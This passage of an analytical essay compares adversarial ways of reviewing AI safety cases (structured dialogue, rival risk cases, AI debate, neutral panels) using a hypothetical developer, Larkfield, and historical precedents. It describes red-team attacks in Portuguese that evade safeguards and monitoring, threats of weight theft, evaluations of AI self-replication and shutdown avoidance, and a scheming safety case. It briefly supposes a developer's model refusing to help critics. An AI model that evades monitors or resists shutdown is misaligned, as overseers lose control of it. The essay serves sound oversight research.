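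Larkfield: 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.035

Hospital: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.32

The two sides are about 28 percentage points apart now, and after the test they will be 10 points apart at most. They mainly disagree about how the test will turn out, so it is well worth running. But if Larkfield would hardly change its mind after a successful attack, that result would push them further apart, and it is better to learn this before paying for the test. Writing the numbers down also makes it harder for the loser to dismiss the test as unrealistic afterwards.

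Evidence on how often opponents change their minds is limited. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves. Still, 27 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. They recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust and a detailed written agreement at the start.

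These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because every respondent came from a project that had finished or nearly finished. The scholars had also chosen to take part, and they had less to lose than a company whose product launch depends on the result.

### An attempt to resolve disagreement about AI risk

Researchers tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk after a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, argued for four months in the tournament without either side materially changing the other's views. One possible explanation was that they had not engaged enough with each other's arguments.

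The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested structured dialogue over eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

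Participants argued on an online forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls and stepped in a few times when the forum became combative. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of the best four.

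The forecasts changed very little. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to their opponents' arguments.

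One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups also had largely different cruxes, so settling one group's doubts would often have done little to settle the other's. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

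Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, because both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave such reasoning more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30 and 40 percent for a broader set of very bad outcomes.

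The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Larkfield and the hospital are 28 points apart, and one test could remove most of the gap because they expect different results from it.

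The institute also chose an unusually hard question, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. By contrast, a red team could attack Larkfield's safeguards in twenty languages within weeks. Dialogue should therefore work better on disputes about test results and about inferences that a further test could check. It may work just as badly on disputes about how many AI-assisted criminals society should tolerate, because that disagreement may come from the parties' basic outlooks, as it did in the study.

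Newer work uses AI to make these exercises less work to run. In *AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise a dispute between psychologists and suggest experiments. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a prompt that makes a model script a debate between two forecasters and then extract the factual questions behind their disagreement. The hospital's engineer could run such a prompt the night before meeting Larkfield. The engineer would still have to ask Larkfield whether its position really depends on those questions, because the model's output is only a guess at what would change the company's mind.

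The rules about changing sides matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares two ways for a pair of AI systems to argue about the answer to a question. In the first, neither can change its answer, so the exchange always runs to the maximum number of turns and ends in disagreement. In the second, both aim to find the correct answer, and each can adopt the other's answer after identifying a crux. Larkfield's representatives will resemble the first pair if their employer has told them never to concede anything.

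### How fair a dialogue is

Structured dialogue does well on notice and the right to be heard. Under SARM, the hospital attaches each objection to a particular part of the case, Larkfield has to respond, and both can look up what the other has said. It is also quick to start, since it needs no new law or tribunal.

SARM does less to provide access to evidence. It requires Larkfield to reply to a query but not to hand over its logs, and Larkfield can reply with an assumption. A confidentiality agreement would let the engineer read sensitive transcripts, but the public might then be unable to read the most important parts of the dialogue.

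The largest gap is that nobody has the authority to decide the dispute. The umpire in an adversarial collaboration helps the parties design a fair test but usually cannot stop a release, and there is no ruling to appeal. If the model is already on sale, a deadlock benefits Larkfield because it can keep selling the model.

Dialogue can also turn into private bargaining. SARM has no move for making an offer, so parties will probably make offers outside the record. Larkfield might promise the hospital free security monitoring if the hospital drops its objection. Both would gain, but other hospitals would face the same attackers without the monitoring, and outsiders would see only that the hospital had withdrawn its objection. Some of the arbiters that Isch and colleagues heard from had negotiated with each side in a separate email thread. In a safety review, this would hide why somebody gave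 in, though it may be a sensible way to calm a quarrel between psychologists. A partial remedy is to publish the reason for every change of position and let anyone else at risk take up an abandoned objection.

The side with more staff has a further advantage. Suppose the engineer raises 40 objections and Larkfield answers each one in five pages. At 20 pages an hour, the engineer needs ten hours to read the answers, and five such rounds would take 50 hours of reading alone. Larkfield can divide the work among thirty people. Page limits would help, and so would a fund to pay reviewers, as long as Larkfield did not control it.

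Nobody has shown that structured dialogue makes reviewers more accurate. Two parties can agree on something false, particularly if one is tired or argues badly, so it is safer to use the method to prepare for a decision that someone else will make. After the ten moves above, a regulator could start with whether Larkfield's main claim still holds without tests in other languages, and whether the company has any further answer on monitoring, rather than with the whole safety case.

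## Setting a risk case against the safety case

In a dialogue like the one above, the hospital's engineer mostly responds to what Larkfield has written. Larkfield's safety case contains nothing about theft of the model's weights, so the engineer has no claim about theft to challenge. The engineer could raise theft in a comment, and Larkfield could reply that it is outside the scope of the case.

In another format, someone other than the developer writes a risk case, an argument that the system is not safe enough, and the decision-maker reads it alongside the safety case.

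### How far the proposal goes

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues recommended setting a risk case against the safety case to put advanced AI systems "on trial". They argue that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Competent third-party experts would write the risk case. The two sides would ideally reply to each other several times and meet in person, somewhat as at the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees. The evaluators would then decide on the basis of both documents. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations to achieve this.

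The recommendation takes up only a few paragraphs of a long paper about how to write safety cases. It leaves open who would choose the experts, what they could see, and which side would lose if the evaluators could not decide. The last gap matters because, if the critics have the burden of proof, they must show that a route to harm works, not just that Larkfield has failed to rule it out.

A countercase, which closely resembles a risk case, is a full argument that the safety case's main claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby propose it as a way to expose doubts while engineers are still building the safety case. They suggest that a different team could write it, though that team could still work for the developer. They see a drawback in complete independence, because outsiders might structure their argument so differently that many of their objections wouldn't apply to the original case. They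 would start by turning each objection the developer thought it had dealt with into a claim in the countercase.

This way of finding mistakes takes few resources, and Larkfield could use it next week. But Larkfield could keep the result to itself, and a team that starts with Larkfield's own list of objections is less likely to consider that the model's weights could be stolen.

### A risk case for Larkfield

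Suppose a regulator pays three security researchers for six weeks and gets them access to the model, its safeguards and the test logs. Of their 300 attempts in Portuguese, 24 get past the safeguards, and monitoring flags only 12 of those. Their main claim is that, under Larkfield's current plans, attackers have a realistic way to get serious help from the model. They support it with three routes to harm.

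| Route | Evidence | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient attacker opens many accounts | Monitoring missed 3 of 30 breakthroughs in Larkfield's own test | Identity checks that make a second account hard to open |
| An attacker writes in Portuguese | Monitoring missed 12 of 24 breakthroughs in the new test | Better safeguards, retested in other languages |
| A thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards | Forty employees can download the weights, and Larkfield has not tested its controls | Access for fewer people, and an outside test of the controls |

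The second route is much worse than the first. Under the same assumptions, an attacker with two accounts has about a 19 percent chance of at least one unnoticed success in English and a 75 percent chance in Portuguese.

Larkfield has to close all three routes, but the researchers need only one to stay open. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where the defender has to protect everything because an attacker needs only one vulnerability. The risks from the routes also add up, as residual doubts do, so Larkfield could keep each route below the 1 percent threshold and still exceed it overall.

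The third row is the best argument for the format, because a reviewer could have questioned all of Larkfield's existing claims without producing it. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case worked partly in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid groupthink, and then take on separate tasks, which can include developing alternative risk pathways. But the outside reviewers marked their objections on a diagram of the developer's argument, so they produced something closer to an annotated safety case than a rival case.

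### The Nimrod Review and the first "risk cases"

The term "risk case" is older than this proposal and originally meant something else. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, blamed the loss partly on the aircraft's safety case. According to passages quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

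*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how this happened. The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The RAF staff who flew and maintained the Nimrods took no part, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had become self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be.

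He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line staff, and keep them short. Each aircraft would still have a single document, meant to confirm that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and nobody would write an opposing case.

The defence secretary's reply appears in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an audit of the new military aviation regulator. He rejected the new name because he thought it would cause confusion, but accepted most of the substance, at least in principle. The services would own the safety case once an aircraft was in use, front-line staff would help to write it, and someone independent would check it. Manufacturers would still supply the initial safety case for the design. By 2012, front-line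 staff were increasingly involved, but the panel had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter.

Feakins and colleagues cite this history to criticize Clymer and colleagues. They object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Clymer and colleagues cover the idea only briefly.

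The complaint about brevity is fair. The point about replacement is also correct, and it makes Haddon-Cave a poor precedent for setting two documents against each other. But "rejected" is too strong, since the ministry mainly turned down a name. None of the recommendations the ministry was answering proposed a two-sided review, so the objection doesn't apply to one, and the Nimrod history doesn't test the idea.

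Someone paid to argue that the Nimrod was unsafe would probably have started with the 40 percent of risks that were still open. It is unclear whether officials would have read such a risk case more carefully than they read the safety case.

### Do opposed advocates help a less expert judge?

A two-sided review makes sense only if a judge who knows less than the advocates decides better after hearing both than after hearing one. Thibaut and Walker's experiments bear on this question, and AI researchers have since tested it more directly, for a different purpose. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. They hoped debate would let people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues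 for one answer, which may be wrong. A developer who presents a safety case unopposed is in much the same position as the consultant.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered difficult reading-comprehension questions about texts that only the advocates could read. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between two people and 74 percent after hearing one human consultant. With AI advocates, they were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after hearing one consultant, with no detectable difference between the two. The AI models of the time argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges could often tell when a single AI consultant was defending one.

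*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024 that help to explain when debate works. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a source text that the judge could not see. They found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate seems to help mainly by passing on knowledge that the judge lacks.

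Debate can also protect people from being talked out of correct beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream views, 22.9 percent of judgements changed from right to wrong after advice from a single AI, compared with 8.6 percent after an AI debate. The single adviser also made people more confident even when they stayed wrong.

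Carro and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test, with 507 human participants. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a lone consultant, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

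This supports the premise only weakly. An accuracy of 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. The reported percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. Judges who start below 50 percent also have more room to improve.

Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by each person's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. If several people judge Larkfield's two documents, they should probably record their votes before they talk.

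Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Current models may well do better, but a regulator that wants an AI system to read both cases should first test it on disputes with known answers.

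### From debates to safety decisions

All these experiments used questions with a known answer, and the advocates usually had equal ability and the same information. In the Larkfield dispute, nobody knows the correct answer and one side controls the logs, so the hospital's expert might have to argue without seeing them.

Even the best of these accuracy figures would be too low for a high-stakes release. Suppose 10 of every 100 models under review are unsafe, and a judge who hears both sides is right 84 percent of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe. On average, the judge accepts 75.6 safe models and 1.6 unsafe ones, so about 2.1 percent of the accepted models are unsafe, roughly twice the 1 percent threshold. The judge also rejects more safe models (14.4) than unsafe ones (8.4). At 57.6 percent accuracy, 7.6 percent of the accepted models would be unsafe. A verdict in Larkfield's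 favour would be useful evidence, but Larkfield would still need better tests.

How much text the judge receives, and how fast, also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to persuade members of the public on British policy issues in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, which disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Those limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

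The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false. This is a problem for any judge who has to rely on the advocates. The study did not directly test a two-sided review, though, because each person heard only one persuader and nobody pointed out the false claims. The participants were also giving opinions on policy, whereas a safety reviewer can check a claim against the logs. The effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but Larkfield's model would be on sale long before then.

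For a dispute about an AI model, the more worrying result concerns unequal access to the most persuasive models. Larkfield can write its safety case with its strongest model, including one it has not released, while its critics must use what is on the market. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could also gain an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The model best able to write the critics' risk case might even be Larkfield's own, and it might refuse to help them.

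A strict limit on length would reduce this advantage, and so would requiring each side to link every factual claim to evidence the other side can inspect. Whether the two sides can reply to each other also matters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) distinguishes debate from "double consultancy", in which the judge reads both sides' arguments but neither side sees the other's. A regulator who received a safety case and a risk case with no replies would be in a double consultancy, and would have to spot false claims without the other side's help.

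### Who writes the risk case, and who pays

The hospital has the strongest motive to write the risk case but has neither the money nor the experts. Larkfield has both, but a team that depends on Larkfield for its next contract has a reason to write a weak one. Public funding, which Clymer and colleagues suggest, is better, and a regulator could recover the cost through a fee on developers as long as the developers did not choose who wrote the risk case. The writers should be paid the same amount whatever the decision. The hospital could have a right to send them evidence, which would give outsiders at least limited standing.

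Writing a risk case takes access as well as money. Researchers with only Larkfield's published summary could have worked out the first route in the table, but they would have needed the model to test the second and access inside the company to find the third. Larkfield should have to give the risk case's authors the same logs and the same unrestricted version of the model that its own red team used. If it refuses, the decision-maker should assume that the missing evidence would have weakened Larkfield's case.

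Secrecy is a bigger problem for risk cases than for most formats, because a convincing risk case is close to a set of instructions for an attack. Its authors could publish the claims and a rough account of the evidence, and give the working prompts only to Larkfield and the decision-maker. The public would then know that an attack in Portuguese succeeded, but not how.

The format does not provide an impartial decision-maker or a way to appeal. If Larkfield's chief executive reads both documents and then approves the release, the company is still judging its own case, though ignoring a written warning might be more embarrassing.

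Presenting two sides can also create false balance. In Lind and colleagues' study, students on opposing sides made lopsided evidence look more even than it was, and two equally polished documents could do the same. If one model in ten is unsafe, and the judge who is right 84 percent of the time has been persuaded that a model is safe, the chance that it is unsafe is 2.1 percent. A judge who assumed even odds because there were two documents would put that chance at 16 percent, and might refuse a model that should have been released to at least a few vetted firms. Conversely, a weak risk case can make a poor safety case look as though it has survived a serious challenge.

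Part of the remedy is to let the authors report that they searched hard and found little. They would list what they tried, how long they spent and what they could not examine, so that the decision-maker could judge whether the search was good enough to count in Larkfield's favour. If researchers must always produce an alarming document, they will produce one even for a safe model, and regulators will stop reading these documents after a few such cases.

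## Hearings before a neutral panel

A decision-maker who receives both a safety case and a risk case may lack the expertise or independence to choose well between them. A neutral panel can make that choice instead. It hears both sides, lets them question each other, and publishes its findings with reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried such a panel in 1980, and American nuclear regulators still use panels to hear objections to reactors.

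### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which became known as the science court. He thought people with political aims often misrepresented scientific facts, which left officials unable to tell what was known. In 1976 a presidential task force he chaired published a plan for testing the idea.

Under the plan, scientists with opposing views argue their positions in public while a neutral referee runs the hearing. *The Proposed Science Court* (Martin, 1977) describes the judges as scientists from outside the disputed field, so they should be able to follow the argument without having already taken a side. The advocates use a form of cross-examination to expose weak points in each other's factual claims. The judges then state what is known and what is not, but do not recommend what the government should do. Their findings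 hold only until new evidence arises.

Suppose a science court heard the Larkfield dispute. The researchers who wrote the risk case would report that monitoring missed 12 of 24 successful attacks in Portuguese. Larkfield's advocate might ask how many of the 24 used the same trick. The judges could find that the true miss rate is probably between 29 and 71 percent if the attacks were independent, and that nobody knows how quickly criminals would discover the attacks. They would not rule on whether Larkfield should release the model.

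The science court was never properly tested. Kantrowitz (1993), in *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, recounts his efforts to arrange a major public test. Minnesota considered a science court for a power line dispute in the late 1970s, but the hearing did not take place.

### Can a panel rule only on facts?

Kantrowitz wanted to settle the facts before discussing values. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, interviewed in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), objects that people cannot debate the science independently of the policy it is meant to inform. She also finds his proposed science court rather elitist. In her version, scientists would argue before a jury of ordinary citizens.

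Whether a system is "safe enough" depends on how often attackers succeed and how much risk is acceptable, and these questions are hard to separate. Suppose someone else sets the acceptable level of risk, and the panel only has to answer yes or no on whether monitoring catches most attacks. The judges must still decide how much evidence they need before saying yes, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be, just as it does for a release decision. They could therefore disagree about whether monitoring catches most attacks even if they read the test results in the same way.

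One reply is that judges can report probabilities or ranges instead of verdicts. The confidence interval from Larkfield's original test implies that an attacker with ten accounts has a chance of about 19 to 95 percent of succeeding at least once unnoticed. A panel could publish this range, and a regulator could apply its own standard of proof. A legislature could also set the standard beforehand so the judges would not have to use their own values.

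Hearings before a neutral panel are a good way to decide how much evidence to require, but a weaker way to decide which question to ask. Larkfield would write a question whose answer is 0.15 percent, and the hospital would write one whose answer is 65 percent. Both answers would be correct, but they would lead the public towards different decisions. It would help to let each side submit questions and require the panel to answer all of them. The judges would still have to make assumptions about attackers where there is no data, and a cautious judge will make different assumptions from an optimistic one.

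So separating facts from values works better for some questions than for others. A panel can probably determine with very little reference to values whether a "blocked" conversation contains working attack code. It should not present a decision about how many AI-assisted criminals are acceptable as a finding of fact. Most inferences in a safety case fall between these two, and for those the panel should at least publish its assumptions, so that others can change them and see how the answer changes.

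### The aspartame board

The closest thing to a science court was the FDA's Public Board of Inquiry on aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G. D. Searle. The agency approved aspartame in 1974. According to the FDA, it set up the board after formal objections about the toxic effects of certain amino acids in animals. The agency suspended the approval in December 1975 while investigators checked whether Searle's studies were authentic.

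That audit covered 15 important studies. FDA staff reviewed three, and pathologists from a consortium of universities reviewed the other 12. According to *Food and Drug Administration*, a 1987 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, the pathologists found minor discrepancies but few, if any, that would significantly affect the conclusions. A panel on an AI safety case might need a similar check, since even three excellent judges cannot rule reliably on the basis of logs that someone has edited.

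The board had three members, all university scientists. FDA staff and the parties could nominate candidates, and the commissioner made the appointments. The board had to consider whether aspartame could cause brain damage, whether it could cause brain tumours in rats, and whether the FDA should allow it. The last question went well beyond Kantrowitz's limits, since he did not want his judges to recommend policy.

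The board heard the scientific evidence in early 1980. According to a statement on the website Diabetic Gourmet, it concluded that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but that there was not enough evidence to rule out that it caused brain tumours in rats. The board therefore recommended against approval until further studies were done. UPI (1987) reports that the vote was 3–0.

The finding on tumours depended on the burden of proof. Searle had to show with "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was safe, and the board concluded that it had not ruled out cancer to that standard, without concluding that aspartame causes cancer. If the objectors had carried the burden, the same three scientists could have recommended approval based on the same rat studies.

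In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board and approved aspartame. Hayes noted that further data from a Japanese study supported his view on tumours. But UPI found that the agency's own experts were divided. The three statisticians on the six-member team helping Hayes agreed that Searle had not proved the sweetener safe. One of them, Satya Dubey, wrote in an internal memo that the tumour data were so "worrisome" that he could not recommend approval.

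The people involved therefore never agreed on the science. GAO examined the procedure and concluded that the FDA had adequately followed its approval process. It found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes to approve.

Hayes may have been right. A scientific finding should change when new evidence arrives, and Kantrowitz's plan allowed for that. But the board had not considered the Japanese data, so the objectors had no chance to question them at its hearing. Hayes could have sent the data to the same three scientists for a short second hearing. That would have taken a few more months, and an approval that followed would have been much easier for the objectors to accept.

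The dispute lasted more than five and a half years from the suspension, and the audit took up much of that time. Aspartame stayed off the market throughout, so the delay cost Searle money but exposed nobody to the alleged risk. If an AI model were already on sale during such a dispute, delay would expose people to the alleged risk while the developer kept earning revenue.

### How nuclear licensing boards work

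The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has much more experience with expert panels. When someone objects to a proposed reactor, or to a change to an existing reactor's licence, the case usually goes to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. Each board has three members, according to the NRC, and issues an initial decision that the commission can review. The members include both lawyers and technical experts. They work for the same agency as the staff who review the application, but do only judicial work.

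A person who wants to take part needs standing. The Atomic Energy Act offers a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected", and the NRC generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor qualify. Local groups often take part on behalf of their members. For example, ExchangeMonitor's *ASLB sets oral arguments for Long Mott application* (2025) reported that San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper was challenging a permit for a small reactor in Seadrift, Texas.

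Boards could also admit people without standing if their participation would be useful, but they almost never did. NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to change the hearing rules, identifies only two proceedings since 2004 in which a board used this power. In one, the organisation the board admitted had standing anyway, and in the other the commission reversed the board on appeal.

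Besides standing, an objector needs at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the application. An objector who is admitted is called an intervenor. A contention is much like a defeater, but it must meet legal requirements to be admitted. The table applies these requirements to the hospital's complaint about Larkfield, as if the NRC's rules covered AI.

| Requirement | What the hospital might submit |
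|---|---|
| A specific issue | The red-team exercise does not show that the safeguards work |
| A brief explanation of the basis | All 2,000 attempts were in English |
| Relevance to this proceeding | The objection concerns the model that Larkfield wants to release |
| Importance to the decision | The law requires safeguards that work for all users |
| Supporting facts or expert opinion | The logs and a statement by a security engineer |
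| A genuine dispute with the application | The page on which Larkfield claims that the safeguards block harmful requests |

At this stage the board decides only whether the issue deserves what the NRC calls an "inquiry in depth", not whether the hospital is right. The test filters out vague complaints, but critics' ability to pass it also depends on what they can read in advance. The NRC expects them to study the public documents and support their claims from the outset, and under the old rules they could not use a later reply to add new evidence. A reactor application is long and largely public, but if the hospital had seen only a summary of Larkfield's safety case, it might not know that the tests were all in English. An AI panel that borrowed the contention rules without requiring similar disclosure would shut out many people with good objections.

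The board also treats a missing analysis differently from a poor one. Larkfield's failure to discuss theft of the weights would be an omission, while the English-only test would be a question of adequacy. Larkfield could resolve the contention about theft by adding a chapter on it. To challenge a weak chapter, the hospital would have to submit a new contention.

The objector first has to show that a contention is admissible. Once the board admits it, the burden of proof shifts to the applicant, who usually has to show that its position on the disputed issue is more likely than not to be correct. This standard would be too low for deciding whether a frontier model that could do severe harm is safe overall, since it could allow the release of a model with a 49 percent chance of being unsafe.

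When the operator of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey applied to renew the plant's licence, a coalition that included Grandmothers, Mothers and More for Energy Safety challenged the plans for detecting corrosion in a steel safety structure. The board admitted one of the coalition's contentions and rejected several others. The operator won on the admitted contention, and the coalition then lost in a federal appeals court. The hearing still tested the operator's inspection plan in public, on one of the issues the coalition had wanted to raise.

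### Cross-examination and the 2004 court case

NRC hearings once resembled trials. Parties could demand documents from each other, take testimony before the hearing, and cross-examine the other side's witnesses. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) made most hearings less formal. Under the resulting rules (eCFR), parties generally cannot conduct their own discovery (compulsory requests for evidence) and have to rely on the documents that everyone must disclose. In an informal hearing, the judges normally ask the questions, though a party can suggest some. To cross-examine a witness, a party has to ask permission and show that the judges need the cross-examination for an adequate record.

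A more formal hearing remained available for some disputes, such as those that depend on an eyewitness's honesty or a person's motives. If two engineers disagree about whether 30 breakthroughs are a large enough sample, written arguments will probably help the judges more than a quick exchange at a hearing. But if a former Larkfield employee testifies that a manager deleted the worst results, the judges should see both of them answer hostile questions.

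Several citizens' groups sued, arguing that Congress had guaranteed the public a formal hearing. Six state attorneys general supported them. In December 2004 the First Circuit upheld the new rules in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America*. According to LexPlug's *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States*, the court held that an agency may replace traditional discovery with mandatory disclosure and may limit cross-examination to cases where it is needed for a full and true disclosure of the facts.

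The judges upheld the rules with reservations. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group involved in the case, quotes them as saying the NRC "came perilously close" to violating the law on administrative procedure. Public Citizen, which also sued, stresses the court's warning that the rules could still be challenged if the NRC applied them in a way that prevented full disclosure. Both groups had lost and had reason to emphasise the criticism, but the passages they quote are clear enough. Under American law, an AI panel could therefore probably omit trial-style cross-examination, as long as critics had another effective way to test the evidence.

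### Delay, and the new rules of 2025 and 2026

Critics of licensing hearings have complained about delay for decades. A 2013 memo to the NRC's chairman cites a study of the time reactors took from the start of licensing to commercial operation. Reactors that started licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months, and a typical one that started in 1968 took seven years and one month. In 1981, the predicted average for 1970 applicants was more than 12 years. The memo also quotes an NRC lawyer who called the structure of hearings a significant reason for the delays, among several.

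These figures are weak evidence of how much time hearings add, because they include construction and the safety requirements changed over the same years. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, attributes many of the longest delays to choices within the commission's control, including the format of hearings and the standards for contentions.

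Nobody seems to publish a reliable success rate for intervenors, and one would be hard to interpret. If an applicant repairs a flaw as soon as an intervenor points it out, the contention ends without a ruling, so the intervenor has no recorded win despite having made the plant safer. An intervenor could also lose every contention and still delay a sound reactor.

In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for existing ones within a year. That November, the NRC (2025) repealed some of its rules on managing hearings and on formal adjudication. In June 2026 it changed the "mandatory" hearings, which it had to hold on some applications even when nobody objected. According to the official notice, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), the new approach lets the public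 comment early without having to seek a contested hearing.

The largest change applies to contested hearings announced on or after December 3, 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three tracks. The NRC expects the standard and focused tracks to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the expedited track less than six. Standing requirements are unchanged, but objectors must now name the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether they allege an omission or an inadequacy. NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file of relevant documents.

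Hearings will also start earlier. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a hearing previously waited for the staff to finish their technical review. It will now begin as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. In The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, says that hearings will finish no later than the staff's review. This should save months, but objectors may have to argue before they can read the staff's analysis, which may be the best independent evidence they will get. They can raise new issues later, though the requirements become stricter after a set date.

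The NRC dropped two of its more controversial proposals. One would have made the parties argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. The other would have required organisations to appear through lawyers. The NRC had defended the second by arguing that its hearings demand substantial legal skill and that non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure. That describes the problem fairly, but it is an odd reason to exclude volunteer groups that cannot afford a lawyer, since simpler rules would have helped both them and the board.

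### Proposals for AI

No one appears to have made a detailed proposal for a neutral expert panel to hear disputes over AI safety cases. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about the June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government, complains that "we have no neutral way to settle it", but favours a bill in Congress as the remedy.

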